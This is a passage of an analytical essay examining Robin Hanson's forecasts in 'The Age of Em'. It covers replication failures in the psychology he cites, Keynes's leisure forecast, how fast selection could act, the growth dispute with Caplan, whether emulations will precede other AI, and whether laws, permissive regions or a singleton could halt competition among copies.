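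One weakness in Hanson's prediction that ems will be early risers is that early risers may do well today mainly because schools and offices open in the morning, so people who are sharpest at midnight take exams and attend meetings when they are tired. An em's employer can set the time of day in the virtual office. It can also save a copy of a lawyer when she is wide awake and start every short task from that copy, whatever the hour. The first group of ems might still include many early risers, since firms would choose whom to scan based on their human careers, but rising early would no longer give them the advantage it gave them as humans.

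Mating preferences are a harder case. In the *Financial Times*, Sarah O'Connor called some of Hanson's forecasts old-fashioned, such as that male ems will prefer signs of youth and fertility while female ems prefer signs of wealth and status. Hanson answered that he had cited research on the subject, but that research describes people who can become pregnant and who live in societies where men have usually controlled more of the money. Ems can't become pregnant, and their wages hardly vary. If evolution built these preferences into the brain, engineers will copy them along with everything else, but if people acquire them by adjusting to their circumstances, ems should acquire different ones.

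Lucas's remedy was to base predictions on things that stay the same when the rules change, such as people's basic tastes and the available technology. Hanson's equivalent is the em's brain, which engineers copy without redesigning. The rate at which a brain tires is therefore fairly safe to carry over, but a list of the habits that help people succeed in today's offices is much less so, because success also depends on the office.

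### Findings that don't replicate

Some of the borrowed findings may not be true of humans either. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, usually with far more participants than the originals. Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The rate was 49 percent in psychology and 42.5 percent in economics, a difference that could be due to chance. In almost 10 percent of cases, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

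Economics did no better than psychology, but the failures matter more for Hanson's psychological forecasts than for his economic ones. His argument that wages will fall rests on supply and demand, which no single experiment could overturn. His personality profile of future minds depends on many separate correlations and on how large they are.

In psychology, the typical correlation shrank from 0.29 in the original papers to 0.11 in the replications. Suppose Hanson relies on a trait whose published correlation with productivity is 0.29. If that correlation holds even among the most productive people, about 95 percent of the chosen thousand should be above the human average on the trait. If the correlation is 0.11, the share falls to about 72 percent, so most ems would still have the trait, but there would be many more exceptions.

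This is probably too harsh on personality research. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues retested only positive results. In 2019, the psychologist Christopher Soto retested 78 published links between personality and life outcomes and found that 87 percent held up, at about three-quarters of their original strength. At that strength, the 95 percent in the example falls only to about 89 percent.

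A forecaster can also get help deciding which studies to trust. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that groups of people predicted replication results correctly 76 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the method. Anyone revising *The Age of Em* could ask a similar group to assess the studies it cites, then drop those the group doubted would replicate.

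One theory that Hanson uses in the book has done especially badly. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that concern people unlike themselves, or that probably won't happen. Someone attending a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration, but the day before it she thinks about how to get there from the hotel. The theory would be natural to apply to ems, since next month is a lifetime away for someone who lives a thousand times faster than a human.

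Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants considered something near or distant, then chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one giving the action's purpose and the other its steps. For example, locking a door could be described as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. If the theory is right, people who considered something distant should choose the purpose more often.

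| Kind of distance | Participants | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | 2,926 | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | No direct original | 0.03 |

Each effect is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.92, a random person from the distant group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the near group about 74 percent of the time, but with an effect of 0.08, this would happen only 52 percent of the time. The negative result for social distance arose because the more abstract answers differed from the others in how pleasant they sounded, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected for this.

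Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which complained of inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reported a reanalysis and a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Some of these complaints may be fair. But *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a SIPS conference on improving psychology, described a project that repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 of them failed to replicate. Bad translations in one project can't explain the failures in the other. Hanson could hardly have known this in 2016, when hundreds of experiments seemed to support the theory, but a forecaster today should leave the theory out.

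### Social scientists as forecasters

Hanson's reply to Jones relies on what experts think of their own theories. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested how well such experts forecast. In May 2020 the organizers gave teams of scientists 39 months of American data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarization and racial bias. The teams predicted each measure month by month for the next year. A second tournament, with more data, began that November.

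The organizers compared the results with three mechanical methods that require no knowledge of society. These repeat the historical average, let the last value drift at random, or extend a straight line. In the first tournament, they also asked 802 members of the public for predictions.

| | May 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures where scientists beat all three mechanical methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
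| Measures where scientists beat the public | 4 of 12 | No comparison |

The scientists beat the public on four topics, but the evidence for this was strong only for life satisfaction. About half the teams used theory or intuition without modeling the data, and in the first tournament they did no better than the public. Teams that did model the data beat the public, and simple models did better than complicated ones. Scientists who had published on a topic were slightly more accurate, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), that a parallel study of psychologists' predictions was similarly disappointing.

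This result counts against a method that starts from theory and has no em data to correct it. But the tournament began early in a pandemic, and the scientists made their largest errors in the first six months, when many of the measures moved sharply. They did better as things began to return to normal. Hanson partly avoids that problem, because most of his book describes the em world after it has settled down and only a small part deals with the transition. Still, he has to make forecasts about people who don't yet exist, while the scientists only had to forecast one year ahead for the same people in the same country.

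Hanson's question is also closer to predicting the result of an experiment, because he asks what would happen if one thing changed. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts of research results from 100 projects, 66 of which had reported their findings. People overestimated the treatments' effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others. Specialists in the relevant field were no better than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters did worse.

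This is the most encouraging evidence for the method, because people evidently can foresee some of how others will respond to a change. But it supports the average of many forecasts, and *The Age of Em* is one man's forecast. If a hundred economists separately forecast the consequences of cheap ems, their average would probably deserve more trust than the book does. Researchers could also try these treatments on living people, but no one has tested how people respond to being copied.

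### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

No tournament has run long enough to test a forecast of values over several generations, but John Maynard Keynes made such a forecast in 1930. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, he predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, which required growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. By the late 2010s, income per head was a little over four times its 1930 level in Britain and about five times in the United States. He had assumed there would be no important wars, but his growth forecast held despite the Second World War.

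Keynes also predicted that people with this much money would work about fifteen hours a week, mostly because they would feel restless without any work, and would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a rather disgusting illness. Full-time workers in both countries still work about 40 hours a week, compared with perhaps 48 then. His forecast looks better if we count part-time work and holidays. The average German worker now works about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week, and people also start work later in life and retire for longer. He was right that hours would fall, but badly wrong about how far. It would be hard to argue that people now see the love of money as an illness.

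His growth forecast extended rates of saving and invention that had held for a long time. The forecast of leisure depended on how fast people would lose interest in having more, and for that he had no data. A simple textbook model shows how much this matters. Suppose people work until another hour's pay is no longer worth the effort, and the effort of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours already worked. Then

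hours = constant × wage^((1 − θ) / (1 + θ))

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth 1/2^θ as much to her as before. The table starts from a 48-hour week and raises the hourly wage sixfold.

| θ | Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | Hours per week after the raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48 |
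| 1.2 | 44% | 41 |
| 2 | 25% | 26 |
| 4.7 | 4% | 15 |

When θ is 1, the raise makes leisure easier to afford but also makes each free hour cost more in lost pay, and the two effects cancel. People would work Keynes's fifteen hours a week only if an extra dollar lost 96 percent of its value to them each time their income doubled. They have behaved as if it loses a little over half. Both numbers are consistent with the same sixfold rise in wages, so Keynes could not have worked out which to use from even a perfect growth forecast.

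Keynes saw part of the problem. He distinguished needs we feel whatever other people have from the need to feel superior to them, and he admitted the desire for superiority might have no limit. But he expected the other needs to be satisfied. Since then, companies have invented many new things to want, and a house near a good school costs whatever other buyers are willing to pay. Most people also can't choose their hours freely. For example, a lawyer who offers to work fifteen hours a week will lose the promotion to one who offers fifty.

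He was also wrong about the love of money. He thought people tolerated greed because it helped build up capital, and would stop tolerating it once there was enough. But nothing removed the people who still loved money when its usefulness had declined. They kept saving, so they kept owning a large part of the capital.

Hanson avoids this mistake because he expects ems to be too poor to relax, and employers to stop copying the ones who try. In that respect, Keynes's failure supports a forecast based on competition. But Hanson also predicts that ems will work harder because they are poor, which shares Keynes's assumption that income strongly affects what people want. With θ at 1.2, cutting the wage to a twentieth would lengthen a 40-hour week to only about 53 hours. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day. If the last century is any guide, poverty alone would not make them work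 that long, and employers would have to find people who already wanted to.

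## Would the equilibrium be reached before conditions changed again?

Finding the people with the best traits and replacing everyone else with their copies would take time, and Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two on the calendar. An equilibrium describes where a population is heading, so it predicts the population's traits only if selection changes the population faster than new conditions change which traits are best.

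Suppose the most profitable workday gets six minutes longer every generation, and in the same time selection closes a tenth of the gap between the actual workday and the most profitable one. The gap then settles at

gap = change in the best workday per generation / share of the gap closed per generation

which is 6 / 0.1, or 60 minutes. A forecaster who predicted the most profitable workday would be an hour out. If selection closed only a hundredth of the gap per generation, the forecast would be ten hours out, which makes it useless.

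### The dreamtime

Hanson thinks people today are far from equilibrium. He calls the industrial era a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people can behave in ways that selection would normally remove. Farming changed people's surroundings faster than their genes could adapt, so culture did most of the adapting. Industry now changes those surroundings faster than culture can adapt, and wealth protects people from many of their mistakes.

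Hanson's best evidence is fertility. In farming societies, richer people had more children than poorer people, but now they have fewer children and fewer grandchildren. An economist in 1800 who reasoned from evolutionary equilibrium would have expected rich families to keep growing. One of Hanson's explanations for the dreamtime relies on construal level theory, which has replicated badly, but fertility fell whether or not that explanation is right.

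Hanson argues that ems would experience their world as changing slowly, so an economy that doubled every month instead of every fifteen years need not leave them even further behind. At a thousand times human speed, a typical em would live through two thousand subjective years in two calendar years. An em lawyer could work for a subjective century without much retraining.

We can check this against Hanson's doubling times for earlier eras by counting 25 years of experience as a generation.

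| Era | Time for the economy to double | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 10,000 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 40 |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 |
| Ems at 1,000 times human speed | 1 month | 3.3 |

By this measure, an em's world is five or six times steadier than ours but only a twelfth as steady as a farmer's. Since Hanson believes that even farming changed too fast for genes to keep up, high speed alone can't bring ems back to equilibrium.

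His better argument is that em growth would come more from extra copies and less from innovation than our growth does. If a city doubles its output by adding more copies of the same computers and lawyers, the best lawyer to copy may stay the same.

### How quickly one clan could replace another

Take a clan of lawyers that starts as one in a thousand of all ems and grows 5 percent more than its rivals in each monthly doubling. While its rivals go from 100 copies to 200, it goes from 100 to 210. Over two years it gains on them by

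1.05^24 ≈ 3.2

so it ends as about three in a thousand. The table shows how much difference the size of the advantage makes.

| Extra growth per doubling | Gain on rivals after 24 doublings | Share after 24 doublings | Time to reach half of all ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3-fold | 0.13% | 58 years |
| 5% | 3.2-fold | 0.32% | 12 years |
| 20% | 80-fold | 7% | 3 years |
| 33% | about 1,000-fold | 50% | 2 years |

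Thinking faster doesn't help this clan much, because it can't grow faster than factories make hardware. Hanson himself argues that em speed should not much increase economic growth. The same limit applies to thrift. The investor who kept 99 percent of her wealth each year instead of 98 needed centuries to pull far ahead. If she and her rival instead made these choices once a month, each time the economy doubled, she would be only 28 percent richer than her rival after two years.

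A clan can rise much faster by taking over hardware that its rivals already use. Suppose employers reconsider their workers once every subjective year, which for a typical em lasts just under nine hours of clock time. If the clan gains 5 percent on its rivals each time, it grows from one in a thousand ems to half of all ems in 52 days. With a gain of only 1 percent, this takes a little over eight months.

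An employer can avoid even this wait. A law firm could give a thousand candidates a subjective month of contract work in 43 minutes, then fill every vacancy, or every job in the firm, with copies of the best one that same day. Testing which candidates stay diligent for ten subjective years would take less than four days.

The forecast is therefore most credible for traits that employers can see in a trial, such as speed, accuracy and calm about the end of a short-lived copy. These could become common within weeks of the first good scans. Trials are less useful for testing whether a clan will keep saving for five centuries, since that takes six months even at a thousand times human speed. A trait that employers can't select for directly has to spread by making the clans that have it grow faster than others, and 24 doublings may be too few for that.

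Norms that a whole society shares are harder still to select. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson explains that one person can adopt a new song or tool alone, but some norms and marks of status are hard to vary among people who deal with each other, so selection has to favor one culture over another. He expects poverty to make this selection much stronger among digital minds. But he is unsure whether they would have enough different cultures to select from, and he sees no reason for their cultures to drift less than ours.

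The shortage of cultures looks serious if, as the book predicts, most ems live in a few large cities. Hanson is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, which suggests that capitalism could select strongly enough to end the drift if people let it. Even so, a return to religion and hierarchy seems one of the predictions least likely to come true within two years. Poor ems might change their opinions without waiting for selection, but they would still need time to build institutions like those that made farmers conform.

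### The dispute over growth

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". In the passages Caplan quoted on Bet On It, Hanson starts from 3D printers that can make about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

Hanson also assumes that the next jump in growth will be about as large as the last two, although two jumps are weak evidence for a third. This assumption gives him a doubling time of a week to a month. The rounded figures in the table above give longer doubling times. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry, and dividing fifteen years by those numbers gives three weeks and twelve weeks.

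Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation, scarce materials and essential tasks that slow humans have to do because ems do them badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. On Econlib, he wrote that the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He said obstacles probably delayed those jumps, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that removed its own obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world, which gives it a strong reason to try. Caplan replied that monthly doubling requires people to overcome an "accelerating series" of bottlenecks. He put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if ems arrive.

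One in a million is hard to defend when factories can already make their own weight in machines within months. But Caplan is right that new obstacles would keep arising. Doubling every month for two years would make the economy 17 million times larger. Sunlight brings Earth roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, so if energy use rose in step with output, ems would need all of that sunlight after about thirteen months. More efficient computers would delay this for a while. A commenter on Hanson's reply calculated that two years of monthly doubling would be enough to surround the sun with thin solar cells, but Hanson sets the whole era on Earth.

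Ten doublings therefore look much more feasible than 24, and Hanson thinks each past era lasted only seven to ten doublings. If a clan grew 5 percent more than its rivals during each of ten doublings, its size relative to theirs would increase by a factor of only 1.6.

If Caplan is right about growth, though, Hanson's account of em psychology becomes more plausible. Suppose ems only doubled the growth rate, so that the economy doubled every seven and a half years. Ten doublings would take 75 years, during which a typical em would experience 75,000 years. Even if hardware were scarce, ems would have little left over from their wages, because they would bid up its rent. Employers would have plenty of time to find the best workers, unless some other technology ended the era first.

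### Would a market settle at all?

A market that adjusts quickly may still not move toward equilibrium. Economists can prove, under standard assumptions, that some set of prices would balance supply and demand in every market at once, but they have no general proof that trading leads to those prices. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that perfectly rational buyers and sellers can produce a total demand of almost any shape. When a shortage raises one price, people change what they buy and sell elsewhere, which can push other markets further out of balance. Herbert Scarf had already constructed a small model economy in 1960 whose prices cycle forever. There may also be several equilibria, and a forecaster can't determine from theory alone which one to expect.

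A single labor market can fail to settle for a simpler reason, which is that clans respond too strongly to the current wage. Suppose clans decide how many lawyers to train by looking at this month's wage, and the new lawyers start next month. The wage is 10 percent above equilibrium, so the clans train enough lawyers to bring the total to 30 percent above its equilibrium number. If each extra 1 percent of lawyers lowers the wage by half a percent, the wage falls to 15 percent below equilibrium. The clans then cut back too far, and the wage rises to 22.5 percent above equilibrium. If they had responded to the first rise with only 10 percent more lawyers, the wage would have gone to 5 percent below, then 2.5 percent above, and soon settled.

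Cheap copying might lead clans to make too many lawyers, since each of a thousand clans could fill the same vacancies overnight. But clans could also learn quickly from their mistakes, sell contracts in advance, and store unwanted lawyers until demand recovered. Even if wages kept swinging, they couldn't stay far above cost for long, because clans would keep adding copies. Hanson's wage forecast therefore doesn't depend on every price settling. Swinging wages are a bigger problem for his forecast of character, because a clan would need savings to survive the bad months, so employers might end up with the most cautious lawyers instead of the most productive.

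### Habits that outlast their usefulness

Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, calls it dangerous to assume that competition makes people converge on the best institutions. He cites the engineer John Watkins, who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. The letters survive because someone who drops them alone only becomes harder to read. Economists call this lock-in, and it can preserve a bad arrangement indefinitely because nobody gains by leaving it first.

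Character could get locked in too. Suppose a sociable lawyer drafts ten contracts a week in a sociable team. A single-minded lawyer drafts only nine there, because she annoys her colleagues, but would draft eleven in a team of people like herself. An employer who replaced one lawyer at a time would never discover the better team. The kind of person engineers happened to scan first might then determine whether Hanson's professionals or Caplan's robot-like workers filled the offices.

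Hanson has a partial answer, because he expects employers to copy whole teams. A firm could try out a single-minded team in an afternoon and switch completely if it did better. It would be much harder to change something that clients, courts and rival firms all had to change together, such as the language of contracts. Hanson also suggests that ems may govern using prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of decisions. He has promoted these markets for decades with mixed success, so people evidently don't adopt an institution just because it would be efficient.

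### What near-perfect copying does

Selection also depends on how faithfully minds reproduce. A human child carries several dozen new mutations, but a computer can compare copies of a file and correct the errors. Shulman argues that harmful or useful mutations would therefore be many orders of magnitude rarer in digital minds than in living things. He uses this to explain how space probes could keep their original goals for billions of years. The same error correction should also slow the drift of values among ems.

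This helps a forecaster who knows whom the engineers scanned, because those people's values would last. It also limits selection, because evolution improves a population only if its members differ, and many ems would be identical copies. Once employers had found the best of the available people and tweaks, improvement would stop until somebody scanned a new person or found a new tweak. Ems could be stuck with the resulting traits for a long time, and those traits might be far from the ones an unlimited search would find.

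Error correction can preserve an em's file, but a lawyer who works for a subjective century will still learn, age and change her mind. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, so clans would have to keep starting again from younger copies. A clan saving for a cathedral could also use stored copies to protect its purpose, by waking its founder once a century and asking whether she still approved of its plans.

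### Which arrives first, ems or other AI?

All this assumes an em era, and Hanson's baseline has one only because other AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He once wrote that their arrival date hardly matters, because even if ems took many centuries, they would come before human-level AI built by ordinary methods. He thinks brains contain unusually well-integrated software that would be extremely expensive for programmers to match.

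Alexander found the evidence for this order lopsided. Hanson set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and relied instead on what veteran researchers had told him. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when ems would be possible. Hanson also cited a study of agricultural research to argue that more funding wouldn't speed up AI much. Alexander added that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology, since they built cars without imitating muscle and the Wright brothers' airplane didn't flap its wings.

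Alexander has been right so far. AI systems already do a good deal of paid mental work, whereas nobody has emulated a mouse brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behavior. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate her style, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary left out.

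Since 2008, researchers have become much better at recording, mapping and simulating brains. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded every spike of at least 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. It is also unclear which biological details an emulation needs, and most models leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

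Memory and the connections between chips reportedly now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing power does. This affects Hanson's reply about subjective millennia, which requires ems that run a thousand times faster than people. Early ems that ran at human speed would experience a two-year era as two years.

Research on fly brains has moved quickly in 2026. In March, the company Eon Systems showed a model of the 139,255 neurons in a fruit fly's brain making a simulated body walk and groom. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. A lawyer who couldn't form memories would be unable to retain a client's instructions. In September, scientists published a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*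 describes as the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,700 neurons, and a human brain has about half a million times as many.

Researchers at Stanford also plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Such a model might predict brain activity well without being any particular person. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, has guessed that the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if work on small brains succeeds. He adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

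Hanson has bet that ems will arrive before human-level AI of other kinds. Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus about the bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in October 2024 they gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning. They gave Caplan an 88 percent chance of winning a bet that world output won't exceed its previous peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043.

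Hanson's later writing is less committed to ems than the book, where their arrival before other human-level AI was an essential assumption. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to cause the next jump in growth, "perhaps" as brain emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms". His posts on cultural drift mention human-level AI and ems together, without saying which he expects first. He hasn't abandoned the scenario, though, and presented it again at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026.

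Ems could still arrive after other AI, perhaps with its help, but they would enter a very different labor market. In the earlier example, running an em cost $1 an hour. If an AI system could draft the same contracts for 50 cents an hour, even an em of the best human lawyer couldn't earn enough to pay for her hardware, and employers would have no reason to hire copies of her.

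## Could law or coordination stop the competition the forecast assumes?

Cheaper AI would remove the demand for ems, but governments could also restrict the supply by forbidding people to copy themselves or limiting how often they do it. In 1994, Hanson thought many voters would want this. People were already upset about genetic modification and cheap foreign labor, and he expected a much stronger reaction to "machine-people" with odd values who would work for less than anyone else.

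### What the forecast needs from politics

Hanson assumes competitive markets and light regulation in his baseline, partly because they are simple to analyze. In a passage that Caplan quoted on Bet On It, he admits to breaking a taboo by assuming that "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable".

Hanson says that many legal regimes would suit his argument, as long as people usually make an em when its work would be worth a few times the cost of its hardware. Wages would still fall if courts required a copy's consent, held clans liable for their members' crimes, or even allowed slavery. Only a limit on copying that held almost everywhere would prevent this. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could achieve such a limit, but he thinks it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He discusses laws against copying and stronger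 global governance only briefly, among the variations near the end of the book.

### Limits that people can evade

Hanson argues that partial limits fail because evolution requires only that minds differ and that some leave more copies than others. If a country limited each clan to a hundred copies, clans that cheated would keep copying, and in time most ems would belong to clans that are good at cheating. He concludes that anything weaker than strict worldwide control may be no solution. In 1994 he warned that even under a world government, people might make uploads secretly and use cryptography to hide them.

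A rough calculation partly supports him. Suppose illegal copies double every month, and inspectors then delete a fixed share of them. If the inspectors delete 60 percent, the illegal population shrinks by a fifth each month, and after two years less than 1 percent of it remains. If they delete only 40 percent, it grows by a fifth each month and ends up 80 times larger. The inspectors therefore have to delete more than half of the copies after every doubling, but they can miss some.

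Clans would also differ in how well they hide. Suppose inspectors catch 60 percent of careless clans' copies each month but only 40 percent of careful clans' copies, and careful clans start with 10 of the 1,000 illegal copies. In the first year the total falls to about 160, and the inspectors seem to be winning. In the second year it climbs back to about 800, with 99 percent belonging to careful clans.

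Large numbers of ems are hard to hide, however, because computers use power and give off heat. Hanson estimated in 1994 that an upload running at 260 times human speed on very advanced hardware would need 16 watts. A thousand of them would use about as much power as a dozen American homes, so a criminal could keep them in a basement. A billion would need the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. Small-scale cheating would probably continue under any law, but it would have little effect on wages worldwide. A country that openly refused to enforce the limit would be a bigger problem, because it could run large numbers of ems without hiding them.

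### The permissive region

Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reprints an exchange in which a Reddit user asked Hanson whether society would try to stop ems. Hanson answered that most places would go slowly, with commissions, reports and small trials, but that a few would let ems multiply freely, perhaps through neglect, and would quickly dominate the world economy. He thought this might lead to conflict but expected the permissive places to win.

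Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) explains that an economy can grow without waiting for skilled labor once its factories can make workers as well as machines.

Suppose a permissive region starts with a thousandth of the world economy, which is roughly the size of Ecuador's. The region doubles every month, while the rest of the world doubles every fifteen years. Ten doublings multiply the region by 1,024, so it overtakes everyone else combined in about ten months. The general formula is

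time to overtake = log₂(rest of world / region) / (1/T − 1/15)

where T is the region's doubling time in years.

| Region's starting share | Doubles every month | Doubles every year | Doubles every 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 months | 7 years | 99 years |
| 0.1% | 10 months | 11 years | 149 years |
| One millionth | 20 months | 21 years | 299 years |

If growth is fast, the region's starting size hardly matters, because a region a thousand times smaller needs only ten more months. The growth rate matters much more. If ems only double the region's growth rate, as in the last column, everyone else has more than a lifetime to respond. Doubling is about the most that Caplan would expect.

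With monthly doubling, the region would be about 15,000 times larger than the rest of the world after two years. This is within the range given in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, where the em economy grows to between thousands and perhaps billions of times the size of the human economy over the same period.

### Materials, blockades and early action

To grow a thousandfold in ten months, the region would need a thousand times as much of nearly everything. If its energy use grew as fast as its output, the region would need as much energy as the whole world uses now. Covering all of Ecuador with solar panels would supply only about half of that. The region would also need metals from other countries, and the most advanced chips currently depend on printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. More efficient computers would help, but the region would probably have to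 keep trading with the countries it was about to overtake.

Those countries could refuse to trade, and they would have some time to decide. The region would make up 0.8 percent of the world economy after three months, 3 percent after five and 11 percent after seven. Governments have acted this quickly before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed an embargo within four days, and a coalition went to war five and a half months later. After five and a half months, the permissive region in the example would have only about 4 percent of world output.

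Hanson discussed this kind of early enforcement in his 2008 chapter on space colonization. He argued that while the region near Earth is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after colonists who break the rules, but it loses this power as its growth slows. With ems, the rule-breakers would be the ones growing quickly, so every month of delay would make enforcement harder.

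A small region might also be able to defend itself. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that North Korea has influence far out of proportion to its economy because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. The region's ems would also have plenty of time to plan, because a typical em would live through more than 450 years in five and a half months. However, the region's factories would have only those months to build weapons.

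Hanson's argument is more convincing if other governments copy the region instead of fighting it. A finance minister who watched a neighbor's economy grow eightfold in three months would face great pressure to allow ems too. Countries do sometimes give up an economic advantage for a long time. Assadi notes that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and that very different countries have similar laws on human cloning. But these rules probably cost each country only a small part of its income, and a ban on ems would cost far more.

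One of Hanson's later ideas, if correct, makes a permissive region less likely. According to Assadi, Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a single global elite, which might in time become a kind of world government. Officials who wanted the approval of the same global community would probably adopt similar rules on copying, so fewer places would let ems multiply through neglect.

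### Bostrom's singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) shares much of Hanson's economics but draws a political conclusion from it. He expects that if uploads can copy themselves freely, average income will fall almost immediately. A government that promised every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt, so welfare payments can't replace a limit on copying.

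Bostrom describes two ways that competition might then change minds. In the first, uploads buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialist modules, because this is cheaper than doing everything themselves, until no complete human-like minds remain. In the second, minds stay whole but lose humor, love, art and anything else that earns no income, and spend all their time on drudgery.

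Bostrom considers whether showing off might preserve these activities, since animals and people often advertise their qualities with displays that take a lot of effort or resources. He has doubts, because minds that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. He doesn't predict that either scenario will happen. He says we have no strong reason to expect evolution to go this way or not to, but if it does, people can avoid the result only by taking control of evolution.

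Stopping the competition would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, which cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship, so long as humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent. In that book, Bostrom considers two main ways a singleton could form. A single project could get so far ahead in machine intelligence that nobody could stop it, or rival powers could unite later by treaty.

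A singleton could leave most competition in place and change only what competition rewards. In an earlier example, an em who insisted on an hour of music in a twelve-hour workday did 8 percent less work and risked losing her job. If a worldwide law gave every em the same hour, employers would gain nothing by avoiding music lovers. The work would need about 9 percent more hardware, and prices would rise to cover it. But if one city ignored the law, its firms could charge 8 percent less than everyone else, so the law needs an authority that can enforce it everywhere.

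Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether anyone could unify power and thought in one stable agency, even on a single planet. A singleton that ruled ems would probably need officials who ran as fast as ems do. Those officials would experience two thousand years during the two-year em era, and no human government has lasted that long. But the singleton would need to control copying for only those two calendar years to make Hanson's forecast wrong. Assadi worries that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a small part of the future, but that worry applies to forecasts about the very long run.

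The permissive region could itself become a singleton. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and that a similar jump might take China or the United States from 15 percent to perhaps 95 percent, which could be enough to conquer the world. A region 15,000 times richer than everyone else could surely impose any law it liked on copying. So the fast growth that Hanson argues would keep other countries from stopping the competition might let the winner stop it.

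Several cities might become permissive and keep each other in check, but they would have to start at nearly the same time, since a city that began three months after its rival would be only an eighth of the rival's size. If one city got far enough ahead, the character of ems would depend largely on that city's politics, and the baseline is little help in predicting what its rulers would want.

### Agreement without a world government

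Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the rise of farming was a case of this. Early farmers ate worse and were ill more often than foragers, but there were more of them, so they won the land. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent another such outcome: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or such an advantage for defense that communities could ignore their rivals. If competition would inevitably win without any of these, then

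P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

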